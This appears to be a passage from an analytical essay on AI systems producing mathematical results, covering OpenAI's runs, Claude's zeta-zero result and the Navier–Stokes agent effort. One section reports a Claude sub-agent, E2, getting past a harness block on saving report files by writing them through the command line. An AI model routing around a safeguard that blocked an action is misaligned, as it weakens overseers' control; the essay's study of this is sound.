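OpenAI's announcement does not include the cost of failures, so the assumption that failed runs cost the same as successful ones could be wrong in either direction. Failed runs may cost more, because they can continue until the budget runs out, while a successful run can stop as soon as it has a proof. They may cost less if the model stops early when it finds no promising approach. The calculation also assumes one attempt per problem. The table shows how much the answer depends on the failures.

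| Average computing per failure | Total for 4,000 attempts | Per result (372) | Per full solution (about 234) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4,700 hours | 13 hours | 20 hours |
| 3 hours | 12,000 hours | 32 hours | 51 hours |
| 9 hours | 33,800 hours | 91 hours | 144 hours |

Even in the most expensive case, fully solving a research problem took six days of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole project would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. The Navier–Stokes effort alone cost millions, according to Scientific American.

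These figures are half of the comparison needed to test the weakest sense of "require", in which autonomy only saves money. The other half would be the cost per solution if a single AI system had managed the same 4,000 problems itself, dropping the hopeless ones early and putting more computing into those that showed progress. The table suggests there was plenty to save: if every problem cost the same, more than 90% of the computing went to problems that yielded no results. But a system could avoid that waste only if it could tell, in advance or early in a run, which problems would yield results.

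### Which problems, and whose groundwork?

The success rate depends on which problems are on the list, and OpenAI chose them. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, nearly five times as high. OpenAI could have picked problems that looked ready to be solved, or obscure questions that no one had seriously tried. Calegari had said in August that AI could now generate a huge number of results good enough for a reasonable journal, if not a great one.

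The October results fit the second suspicion poorly. They include 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems ranked as the most important in mathematics. Even if OpenAI posed all 500, the model got results on at least 18% of the ones it tried, about twice its overall rate. A ranking by AI systems is a doubtful measure of importance, but if the release had consisted mainly of neglected, easy questions, the model should have done worse on well-known problems than on the rest.

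It is harder to rule out that the problems were ripe, meaning that earlier work had already brought them close to a solution. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, had proved a weaker version of one of the August results in 2016, after working on the subject for a couple of years in graduate school. The result concerns games in which two players who share quantum particles play many rounds at once, and it describes how quickly their chance of winning every round falls as the number of rounds grows. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen observed that Astra's proof starts where the 2016 paper left off. It overcomes the earlier strategy's limits with techniques that specialists in neighboring fields probably already knew. So a run with a small budget finished the work, but it relied on a person's years of persistence.

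The same could be said of nearly any proof. Wiles, for example, relied on Ribet and on decades of other people's theory. Yuen's paper had also been available to everyone for ten years. Still, this reliance on earlier work limits what a low price can show. A single prompt may be enough to finish a research program that people have mostly completed, but not to solve a problem that nobody has started on.

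Better attribution would make the two cases easier to tell apart. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps required new ideas and which were already well known. Huiberts accuses OpenAI of neglecting this duty, dividing 372 results among 719 files, and leaving in errors serious enough to justify retraction. Most of the complaint is about how to treat other mathematicians, but readers also can't judge how much the model did on its own unless a paper separates its new steps from borrowed ones.

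To correct for selection, Harvey proposes that a developer commit in advance to a set of open problems and count every failure. First Proof came close to this, but it had only ten questions, and someone had already answered each of them. A larger version would need a list of problems from outsiders, a published budget and a rule against adding hints.

### The prompts

A single prompt could contain a lot of an expert's own research, such as a promising method, a list of relevant papers, or a warning about approaches that had failed. The run would then look more independent than it was. In August, Willison asked to see the prompts. In October, OpenAI published ten of them, along with ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

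The ten are a small sample of the 372, and OpenAI chose them. The project's scale is a better reason to doubt that experts wrote detailed hints, because writing them for 4,000 problems across most of mathematics would have taken an enormous amount of specialist time. Alpöge's five results with a generic prompt are another reason to doubt it for August. But a handful of the most important problems could still have received special treatment, and those matter most to a question about the deepest mathematics.

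### The nine in ten

About 3,600 problems remained without a result. Someone who thinks deep mathematics needs sustained research could say they would expect this, because bounded runs solve only the problems that happen to have a short solution, and the rest need a different way of working.

Failures in August were a poor guide to what models would soon solve. Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the quantum games problem about a month before OpenAI's announcement, and it made little progress. Then Astra solved the problem, and Claude Fable solved it within a day. The August batch also included new lower bounds on the number of arithmetic steps needed to compute the permanent, a quantity that resembles the determinant of a matrix. These bounds fell far short of proving the conjecture that VP and VNP are different, which also concerns the permanent, but OpenAI had a proof of that conjecture less than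 four months later. A problem that a model fails to solve in a three-hour run might therefore need a research program, but it might equally need a longer run or the next model.

The hardest problems give the objection more support. After the August release, Brown regretted that the team, which had spent little on each attempt, had not yet solved any Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes solution followed in September, from a vastly larger effort. In October, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was the exception to the standard procedure. OpenAI used something bigger than one prompt and three hours on the problems that mathematicians prized most, which suggests that the standard procedure had not been enough at that level of ability. The bigger method need not have been a research program, however, since a developer can also enlarge a bounded run.

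### Is this still question answering?

Three hours is a long time to spend on one question. The model used between 1 million and 20 million tokens per result, by the estimate of Leech and colleagues, or very roughly 750,000 to 15 million words. With that many tokens, it can guess at a lemma, find that it fails, try another and return to the first with a new idea. Such a system wants the proof in Soares's behaviorist sense, at least while the run lasts. Someone could therefore argue that the October results came from hundreds of small autonomous investigations, whose serial depth might match that of months of human work, rather than from a passive oracle.

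This is a fair description of what probably happens inside a run, and it weakens the idea that bounded runs are safe because nothing goal-directed happens in them. The case for treating them differently from long-horizon autonomous agency has to rest on their limits. Somebody else chose the problem, and the agent could choose which lemma to try but could not switch to another conjecture. It also kept no goal after the run ended. On the four scales introduced earlier, such a run scores moderate on autonomy and low on the other three, as long as the agent could not obtain more computing power for itself.

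The October runs are harder to classify because OpenAI's three-hour figure is the average time used by the successful runs, not a limit set beforehand. A run that ends when the model accepts its proof may look just like one with a strict cap, unless the model never produces a proof it accepts.

The other detail is that one run may have used the output of earlier runs. One October paper is on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, the question of whether an algorithm could tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release. A single run may have produced all three manuscripts. If not, a person or a program gave the output of earlier runs to a later one, and the proof came from a short research project made up of several runs, each with a fixed budget.

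Outsiders would need the full record of the model's work to settle this, but OpenAI has published only summaries. Leech and colleagues object to calling these "reasoning traces" because they are compressed accounts of what the model tried. Yuen found the same problem in the document that accompanied the quantum games proof in August. It goes straight from the problem to the key idea, without showing why anyone would have thought of it or how many other ideas the model had discarded first.

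## What does a model do when it runs its own investigation?

Anthropic has published much fuller records of a result that Claude found in early August 2026. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2. Claude raised this bound to 67.2% while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The records cover how Claude divided up the work, what it did after failures, and what a person told it. They are imperfect evidence because Claude wrote the commentary on its own logs, and the logs omit its private reasoning.

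### What Claude proved

Claude (2026), in *More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function*, traces the earlier progress. Selberg proved in 1942 that a positive share of the zeros lies on the critical line. Levinson reached one third in 1974 with a new method, which others refined to reach 5/12 in 2020. Claude started instead from a 1973 argument by Montgomery, who assumed the Riemann hypothesis and deduced that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple (not repeated). Other mathematicians had recently shown that Montgomery's calculation with primes works without the assumption, and two of them had asked in print what would follow if the rest of the argument didn't need it either.

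Claude's proof uses a matrix, a square table of numbers, that mathematicians can calculate from either the primes or the zeros. The matrix has characteristic numbers called eigenvalues. Each distinct zero on the line can add at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair can also add at most one.

Suppose a long stretch contains N zeros, with s distinct ones on the line and p pairs off it. Then s + 2p is at most N, and the matrix has at most s + p positive eigenvalues. A calculation using the primes shows that the eigenvalues add up to about N and their squares to about 4N/3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at least N² ÷ (4N/3) = 3N/4 of them are positive, so s + p is at least 3N/4. Doubling this and subtracting s + 2p ≤ N gives s ≥ N/2, so at least half the zeros are on the line. Claude later found a sharper inequality that gives a lower bound of 4N −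 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3, and a better choice of matrix raised this to 67.2% of N.

This method cannot prove the full hypothesis, because it deals with zeros in bulk and could miss a few that are off the line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* points out that even a result of 100% would leave room for exceptions, because they could be a vanishing share of infinitely many zeros. The revised version of Claude's paper explains that the facts Claude used about the zeta function also hold for some similar functions that do have zeros off the line, so those facts alone cannot rule such zeros out. The method also cannot raise the percentage above about 68.2%. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the result seemed to supply a "new real idea" but offered no path to proving the hypothesis.

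### Sixty agents and a list of failures

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude tried 650 ideas in its first session, and none worked. It found the new result in the second. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens in total, about one and a half times the upper estimate for an average result in OpenAI's October release.

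Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, an account Claude compiled from the logs, describes the second session, which began about ten days after the first and lasted 54 hours. Claude had no memory of the earlier conversation, but it found files on the machine, including a list of 106 ideas that had passed their own tests. It sorted all 106 ideas into restatements of known theorems, statements equivalent to the hypothesis, numerical checks that proved nothing general, and near-tautologies. From then on, it used the list mainly to tell other agents what not to repeat.

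The instance of Claude that talked to Sumner, which the account calls the coordinator, did almost no mathematics itself. It launched sub-agents, separate instances of the same model, and gave each a written brief. Each brief contained a target, a list of earlier reports to read, and usually the coordinator's forecast of the outcome. The coordinator also asked sub-agents to test their arguments on a similar function for which the hypothesis is false, since an argument that "proved" the hypothesis for that function had to contain a mistake. A sub-agent saw only its brief and the files it was told to read. When it finished, the coordinator read its final message and decided what to launch next.

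The account sorts the 60 launches by what they turned out to be for:

| Purpose | Sub-agents |
|---|---|
| Attempts on the hypothesis that failed or went unused | 30 |
| Checking other agents' claims | 13 |
| Side results and tools | 7 |
| Useful to the paper, but outside the proof | 6 |
| Core ideas of the proof | 2 |
| Writing the paper | 1 |
| Reviewing the literature | 1 |

Some sub-agents delegated work in turn. They launched four more agents, three to search the literature and one to attack a claim.

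The first two waves of attempts produced only dead ends and restatements of the problem. Sumner took their convergence as a sign of progress. The coordinator disagreed, saying that identifying an obstacle was different from finding a way past it. When Sumner asked what steps would bring a proof closer, it proposed six successive subgoals, starting with a program for rejecting bad ideas and ending with the hypothesis itself. Sumner told it to try all six at once.

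R4, one of the agents on the ladder, tried to construct an object from which the hypothesis would follow. The attempt failed because the density R4 calculated from the primes had to be positive everywhere but was negative along 21% to 38% of the stretches it examined. The coordinator reported this to Sumner and did nothing more with it for twelve hours.

### Three and a half hours with E2

About 21 hours into the session, Sumner asked for more ideas and directions. The coordinator proposed seven and launched four. One of the four, assigned to a sub-agent called E2, tried to make use of R4's obstacle. In the kind of matrix described above, negative eigenvalues correspond to zeros off the line, so a limit on the number of negative eigenvalues, calculated from the primes, would also limit the number of zeros off the line.

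Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* is an annotated transcript of E2's run, which began at 21:29 UTC on August 3. E2 read the earlier reports for seven minutes and then produced no visible output for 32 minutes. At 22:18 it started writing up why the plan could not work, explaining that there was "nothing to fit." Every zero calculated so far lies on the line, so the correctly defined matrix has no negative eigenvalues in any range E2 could test. R4's negative numbers had come from a different object.

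The model kept working anyway. Its first numerical test seemed to show 33 negative eigenvalues, which would have contradicted its own argument, but they disappeared when it used a more reliable counting method. At 22:31 it added a column to a results table for a lower bound on the number of positive eigenvalues, calculated only from the primes. The transcript doesn't show why. At 23:48, after writing almost nothing for about 37 minutes, it wrote out the full argument for one half. The argument counted positive eigenvalues to guarantee zeros on the line, rather than negative ones to limit the zeros off it.

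E2 then tested its theory's prediction that a certain ratio would approach 0.750 at great heights. For the primes, the ratio was 0.766, 0.762 and 0.757 at three increasing heights. E2 also ranked the ways it might be wrong and put "Too strong to be new" first. At 01:03 it returned its report with the verdict "PARTIAL" and a request for referees.

An appendix to Claude's paper calls the discovery an accident and says that this line of work was not aimed at the proportion of zeros on the line. The brief in the transcript contradicts this. The coordinator had asked whether the negative-eigenvalue route could reproduce a theorem of exactly that kind, and called this a valuable prize. E2 found that the recommended route did not work and used a different one to reach a goal the coordinator had already named. Scientific American's report that Claude quickly gave up on the hypothesis and turned to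 a similar-sounding question is also misleading, because the coordinator was still looking for ways to attack the hypothesis when it launched E2.

E2 also dealt with obstacles unrelated to mathematics. Its calculations ran so slowly that one hit a ten-minute time limit. E2 measured the machine's load, found that its own parallel threads were the problem, and switched to a single thread, which was hundreds of times faster. Earlier, the software running the agents had blocked it from saving a report, with a message that sub-agents should return findings as text and not write report files. E2 wrote the same file through a command line instead, and did so for every later file.

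The blocked file is a small example of what Soares's critics and defenders were arguing about. E2's brief required it to keep its reasoning in files, so it faced conflicting instructions. Its workaround did no harm and made most of its argument readable to outsiders. But the software had blocked an action and displayed a reason, and E2 replanned to get past the block as it did with obstacles in the proof.

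### Doubt, repair and a crash

The coordinator told Sumner that E2 had made an extraordinary claim and that "my prior is that it's wrong." Within ten minutes it had launched three hostile referees, each attacking a different part of the argument without access to the others' work. One invented hundreds of zeros off the line and tried to make the method wrongly certify them as on it, but the method never did. This referee also found a gap in the written proof and suggested a repair, which a fourth referee made rigorous.

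Other sub-agents searched for earlier work, which E2 could not do because it worked without the network. Claude downloaded 54 papers in all, according to Anthropic. The sub-agents confirmed that mathematicians had already published the calculation with primes that the argument relied on, and that removing Montgomery's assumption was still an open problem. Another agent proved the prime calculation from scratch without seeing E2's version.

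While a sub-agent was writing up the result, Sumner told Claude to improve it to two thirds. The coordinator saw two possible ways to do this and briefed an agent on each. One got only from 50% to 50.66%. The brief for the other, E2-pairs, steered it toward a method that would not have worked, but the agent's experiments contradicted the brief's premise. After just over three hours, E2-pairs saved the sharper inequality to disk with a five-line proof, four minutes before an infrastructure error stopped it mid-sentence.

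According to the campaign account, after the agent failed, the coordinator read its files, identified the inequality as important, and checked the proof line by line. Within seven minutes it had restarted the agent and launched two more referees. The restarted agent completed the argument for two thirds in eleven minutes. This is a clear step above a bounded run on the scale for persistence of the goal, because the goal and the records survived a failure without a person having to recover them.

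The referees were not sure enough of the final result. One put the chance that the new inequality was correct at 99% or more, but gave the complete theorem only about 40%, because so much depended on the prime calculation. The coordinator concluded that more checking by copies of itself would add little and that "The next reader should be a person." Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician, Ralph Furman, then studied the argument, and Claude worked with their colleague Eric Easley to produce a proof in Lean.

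### Was "keep going" a decision?

Anthropic's announcement says that Sumner left the mathematical choices to Claude and mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going" or "believe in yourself". The campaign account adds that Sumner suggested starting points for three of the early attempts, all of which failed. Sumner also chose to pursue all six subgoals at once, asked for new directions after most of them had failed, and set the target of two thirds. None of these messages contained a step of the proof.

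Someone could reasonably call this input trivial. A short script could send "keep going" whenever Claude stopped, and a person who mistakes dead ends for momentum is hardly directing the research. Even the target of two thirds added little. When Sumner asked Claude to guess the next request, it predicted a push to two thirds, and it had already judged that goal reasonable by the time the instruction came three minutes later.

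But the outer loop includes the decision to continue, even if it takes only a few words, and the timing of Sumner's messages mattered. When told to resume at the start of the second session, Claude replied that none of its 106 ideas was even a partial proof. It agreed to a full effort only after Sumner pressed it. About 21 hours later, nearly everything had failed again, and Claude had not followed up on R4's useful obstacle for half a day. Sumner then asked for more directions, which led directly to E2. Without that request, the session might well have produced only negative results.

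Sumner and the coordinator therefore split the outer loop. Sumner chose the problem and decided whether to go on. The coordinator chose the approaches, the number of agents for each and the results worth keeping, and it recommended when to stop. An automatic message might have done Sumner's part equally well, but nobody has published a comparison in which the same model starts from the same files with scripted prompts or none. The appendix to Claude's paper offers its advice on prompting as "a sample of one". Sumner's first session on the same problem produced no proof, so encouragement alone was not enough.

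### A refutation with no human input

Two months later Anthropic reported a case in which nobody had to encourage the model. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that gives a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each condition involves at most three variables, and the task is to determine whether any choice of values satisfies them all. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. Faster methods existed, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) states the hypothesis briefly for general readers.

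Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so for every c > 0 the algorithm is eventually faster than 2^(cn). The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. The proof has a Lean version.

According to the paper's provenance statement, an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The statement doesn't give the duration of the run, the prompt or the number of agents. A single agent producing 100 tokens a second would have needed about 39 hours, but many agents working in parallel could have finished much sooner. The 14 million tokens are what the model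 used, which may differ from any limit set beforehand.

"No human input" presumably covers the time after someone posed the problem. On that reading, the refutation shows that a model can get from a question to a famous result without a person telling it to carry on, but not that the model ran a research program. The published facts fit either a single agent following one line of thought or a coordinator with dozens of sub-agents and a long list of failures. A script could also have supplied the equivalent of "keep going". The token count doesn't help distinguish these possibilities, since it falls within the range estimated for OpenAI's single-prompt results.

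### How much of a research program was there?

The August session fits the definition of a research program in every respect except its length. E2 started from R4's failure, much as Wiles's last step came from a method that had failed. The work had subgoals, delegation and written records, and each round depended on the one before. The second session began with files from the first, so the work was not a bounded run even in the loosest sense. All of this happened within 54 hours. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that the result was further evidence that AI can do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

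Agents can have less to decide in a much longer run. In Anthropic's account of formalizing Fermat's last theorem, a team of agents worked for a little under two weeks and used about six billion output tokens, almost 200 times as many as the two sessions on the Riemann hypothesis combined. But the agents had a plan that closely followed Wiles's original proof, so they didn't have to find the overall argument themselves.

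The August session's main new ingredient was a short inequality, and mathematicians had already supplied the number theory around it. They had expected the Riemann hypothesis to need a body of theory built up over time, which the session did not produce. Little carried over between sessions, either. In its account, Claude traces nothing in either argument to the first session's output, though it says some entries on the old list might have prompted the coordinator to think about eigenvalue signs. The old files kept later agents from repeating failed ideas but contained no partial results for them to extend.

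The coordinator's memory was unreliable even within 54 hours. It credited the fourth referee with repairing E2's proof, but according to the logs, the first referee had proposed the repair. The mistake ended up in the paper's appendix. It didn't affect the proof, but in a project lasting months, a similar mistake about why an approach had failed could lead every later agent to avoid an approach that works.

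The session also falls short of long-horizon autonomous agency, because Sumner made some of the decisions. The coordinator controlled part of the resources, since it could launch copies of itself and divide the work among them. Anthropic has reported token use but no cap, so outsiders cannot tell how close the coordinator came to setting its own budget. But the coordinator made no network requests, and E2 ran all its calculations on the crowded machine it had been given.

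## Can thousands of agents working for days replace months of work?

Claude's 54-hour session in August involved about 60 sub-agents. A month later, OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem and had a proof in less than four days. If extra agents could always make up for lack of time, a developer with enough hardware could finish months of research in a week and would never have to leave a system running for longer.

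### What the agents had to prove

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity or blowup. The official prize problem has four versions, and proving any one of them is enough. Versions A and B state that a fluid with no outside force always keeps flowing smoothly. C and D state that it can break down for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force.

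The hard part of C is keeping the force smooth. Anyone can write down a flow that blows up, insert it into the equation, and define the force f as whatever makes the two sides equal. But a force found this way normally becomes infinite along with the flow. For it to stay smooth, the other terms in the equation have to grow without limit and still cancel almost exactly. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as it narrows, while its total energy stays finite. This solution proves both C and D.

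### Eighty-eight hours

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important questions. OpenAI divided the agents into groups, within which they could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups got versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others got C and D.

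OpenAI also included some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a flow that blows up with no outside force. This surprised OpenAI and made Navier–Stokes look like the most promising of the big problems. The company moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and upgraded them to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

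Later, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to other groups in new prompts. The OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared the process to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026). The group that found the proof had received such prompts, and it finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version, but Hansen's *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) showed that this version does not correspond to the written proof.

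OpenAI changed the plan, the prompts and even the model in response to early results, and it has published no limit set in advance, so this was closer to a four-day research program than a bounded run. People at OpenAI made most of the high-level decisions. They chose the problems, decided what the Euler result meant for the rest, and moved the agents, while the agents found the mathematics. It is less clear who selected the insights that passed between groups, since TechSpot credits the researchers and OpenAI mentions only that it used Codex.

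### A hundred agent-years

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would amount to 880,000 agent-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about 100 agent-years.

The calculation assumes that all 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes from start to finish, which is unlikely. OpenAI gives 10,000 as the rough size of the group that found the proof, so all of them were on this problem by the end. But OpenAI transferred agents to Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result, which took about 50 hours, leaving at most 38 of the 88 hours. If the group reached its full size only then, its final phase took at most 380,000 agent-hours, or about 43 agent-years. This excludes the hours of other groups that were also working on Navier–Stokes.

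The token count is a more reliable measure. OpenAI reports using about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, or 13 million per agent if 10,000 agents shared the work equally. Each agent would then have used nearly as many tokens as Claude used in total to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical October result took 1 million to 20 million tokens, so Navier–Stokes took 6,500 to 130,000 times as many.

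OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's own cost to run the unreleased model could be quite different.

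An agent-year is not equivalent to a year of a researcher's work. Agents don't sleep, so 880,000 agent-hours is 100 years of continuous work, but a mathematician might work 2,000 hours a year and would take 440 years to work that many hours. An hour of an agent's time also produces something different from an hour of a person's. Generating 13 million tokens in 88 hours means writing about 41 tokens a second, or roughly 110,000 words an hour. No mathematician writes that fast, but most of those words probably went into attempts that led nowhere.

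The agents were also copies of one model. They had the same knowledge and probably the same blind spots, so the thousandth agent added less than a thousandth mathematician with a different education would have. They could divide up the work but could learn from one another only by reading messages or new prompts. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. Mathematicians get better at a subject as they spend years on it, while the agents could keep notes but their model improved only when OpenAI replaced it.

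In November, mathematicians showed that a fluid can blow up without any outside force, so at least some of the agents assigned to A or B had been trying to prove something false. OpenAI could not have known this in September, and trying both sides of an open question is sensible, but the total includes those agents' hours along with the hours of the agents that found the vortex.

### Why more agents stop helping

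Suppose a proof needs 20 lemmas, and nobody can state a lemma until they have proved the one before it. Each lemma has 100 plausible proof ideas, and each idea takes an hour to test. In the worst case, the idea that works is always the last one tested.

| Agents | Time to finish | Agent-hours used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 hours | 2,000 |
| 10 | 200 hours | 2,000 |
| 100 | 20 hours | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 20 hours | 200,000 |

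With up to 100 agents, the time falls in proportion to the number of agents and the total work stays the same. Beyond that, each lemma still takes an hour, so 9,900 of the 10,000 agents have nothing useful to do on this proof. The serial depth is 20, so only faster agents could finish the 20 successive steps in less than 20 hours.

Real research is less rigid than this. Spare agents could look for a different proof that needs only eight lemmas. They could also guess what an earlier step will establish and start on a later one, as mathematicians do. In the finished proof of Fermat's last theorem, Ribet's step depends on Wiles's, but Ribet proved his eight years earlier. So a long chain of lemmas in a finished proof doesn't show that people or machines had to find them one at a time.

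OpenAI gave the Navier–Stokes agents the Euler solution, which it could do only after the Euler agents had found it. Putting 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes during the first two days would not have made that solution available earlier. More agents working on Euler might have found it sooner, but OpenAI has not published a comparison.

Machines can also go through the steps faster than people can. At 100 tokens a second, a single agent writes about 32 million tokens, or more than 20 million words, in 88 hours. A chain of reasoning in which each token depends on the one before could have been that long. The problem may therefore have needed a lot of serial work, even though the agents ran for only 88 hours. They may have gone through a sequence of failures and corrections that would take people many months, with the thousands of copies helping mainly where there were many options to try.

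### The other five problems

In September, the Clay Institute's list had five open problems besides Navier–Stokes: the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the Yang–Mills mass gap, a question about quantum fields. OpenAI attempted all five and reported no results on any of them. Subtracting the tokens for Navier–Stokes from the total leaves about 170 billion for everything else, including the easier problems. If OpenAI had split all of those tokens equally among the five, each would have received 34 billion, more than 1,000 times what Claude used in the two sessions that led to its two-thirds result.

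This is a counterexample to the idea that enough agents will solve anything within days. But it doesn't show that the five problems needed months, because OpenAI cut the attempts short. Once Euler was solved, agents switched from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI has not said how many remained, whether any group was making progress, or how large the groups were.

OpenAI's decision resembles the earlier example in which ten approaches share 100 hours of computing and a short trial of each shows where to use the rest. It worked here, but it gave the solved and unsolved problems unequal chances. A fairer test would have kept 10,000 agents on each problem for the full 88 hours.

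Eleven weeks later, Alpöge released the proof of one of the five, the Riemann hypothesis, after months of guided work with Claude. The longer effort may explain the success, but so may a different model or an expert's choice of approach.

### A year of work by two mathematicians

Alpöge was also working on fluids, with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two began about a year before OpenAI's announcement, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They started from the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Spain who had found a new way to make fluids blow up using an outside force.

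As Tao (2026) explains, the method starts with a smooth flow and repeatedly adds small, localized ripples. The larger, slower motion amplifies each new ripple exponentially, so that it dominates the flow by the time the next, finer ripple is added. The ripples hardly affect the larger motion in return, which makes the process easier to control. Every layer depends on the one before, and there are infinitely many of them, so the construction has infinite serial depth. The argument's serial depth is still finite, because the proof only has to show how to get from any layer to the next.

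By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used this method to make a version of the Euler equations blow up, but only with a rough force, because the smooth forces needed for each layer added up to one that was not smooth. Buckmaster and Alpöge, who took up the method in 2025, progressed slowly for most of their first year. On August 15, 2026, they obtained blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and a week later they had a Lean-checked proof. Buckmaster wrote that the first version was "the most horrendous I have ever read", as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. He and Alpöge had planned to spend longer making it readable, but released it late on September 7 after hearing that OpenAI had heard about it.

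OpenAI had therefore gone further in four days than the pair had in a year, at least on Navier–Stokes. But its result relies on the outside force. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* points out that most experts leave this force out of the problem because they had assumed it didn't affect whether the fluid blows up. The proof meets the official conditions, but some mathematicians might consider the force a loophole, and it was unclear whether anyone could extend the proof to a fluid without it.

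On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an external force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a proof of blowup for the unforced Euler equations, a result OpenAI's agents had already proved by another route in September. Both of their proofs have Lean versions and relied heavily on AI (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

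The new Navier–Stokes proof starts from a computer calculation instead of adding layers of ripples. The calculated flow nearly repeats itself at fixed stages, each time smaller and faster, and the proof shows that an exact solution exists close to it. Tao calls this one of the expected paths. It also resembles the computer-assisted approach that Quanta Magazine describes as the dominant one since 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used it to find a blowup for the Euler equations inside a cylinder.

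The longer effort produced the stronger theorem, but that doesn't show the theorem needed 14 months. AI models improved greatly over that period, so the slow months may have been due more to the earlier tools than to the problem. After September, the pair also knew that an AI system had found an unforced blowup for Euler. OpenAI's agents had stopped once they met the official conditions. An unforced blowup would have met them too, since zero is a smooth force, but nobody has reported whether 10,000 agents could have removed the force if they had been told to and given another week.

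### Did the 88 hours start from scratch?

Buckmaster became suspicious on hearing that OpenAI's proof used an outside force, because almost nobody else Buckmaster knew of was working on that approach. In the statement released with the September results, Buckmaster accuses no one, but says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt only after information about the pair's progress reached the company. Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex throughout the project, and asked OpenAI whether the new model had been able to see them or had trained on them. According to the statement, OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training.

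OpenAI agrees that a rumor prompted its effort. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. In its original announcement, it said it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but called this unlikely. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That period includes the August 15 breakthrough but not the earlier drafts.

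The mathematics gives each side some support. According to Scientific American, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, told reporters that the model solved Euler by totally different means from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method to theirs. OpenAI had solved the unforced version of Euler, which the pair had not. But in *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, OpenAI's agents add a localized oscillation to a smooth flow, amplify it, and repeat the step at a new scale. This broadly resembles the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, though the details may have little in common.

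OpenAI could have found that method without the pair's drafts, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published it and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. It also could have considered outside forces without a tip, since versions C and D of the official problem include them and OpenAI gave every version to at least one group. An innocent explanation is therefore plausible but not certain, because only OpenAI can check what went into the model's training. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) states that no evidence proves the pair's private work trained the model.

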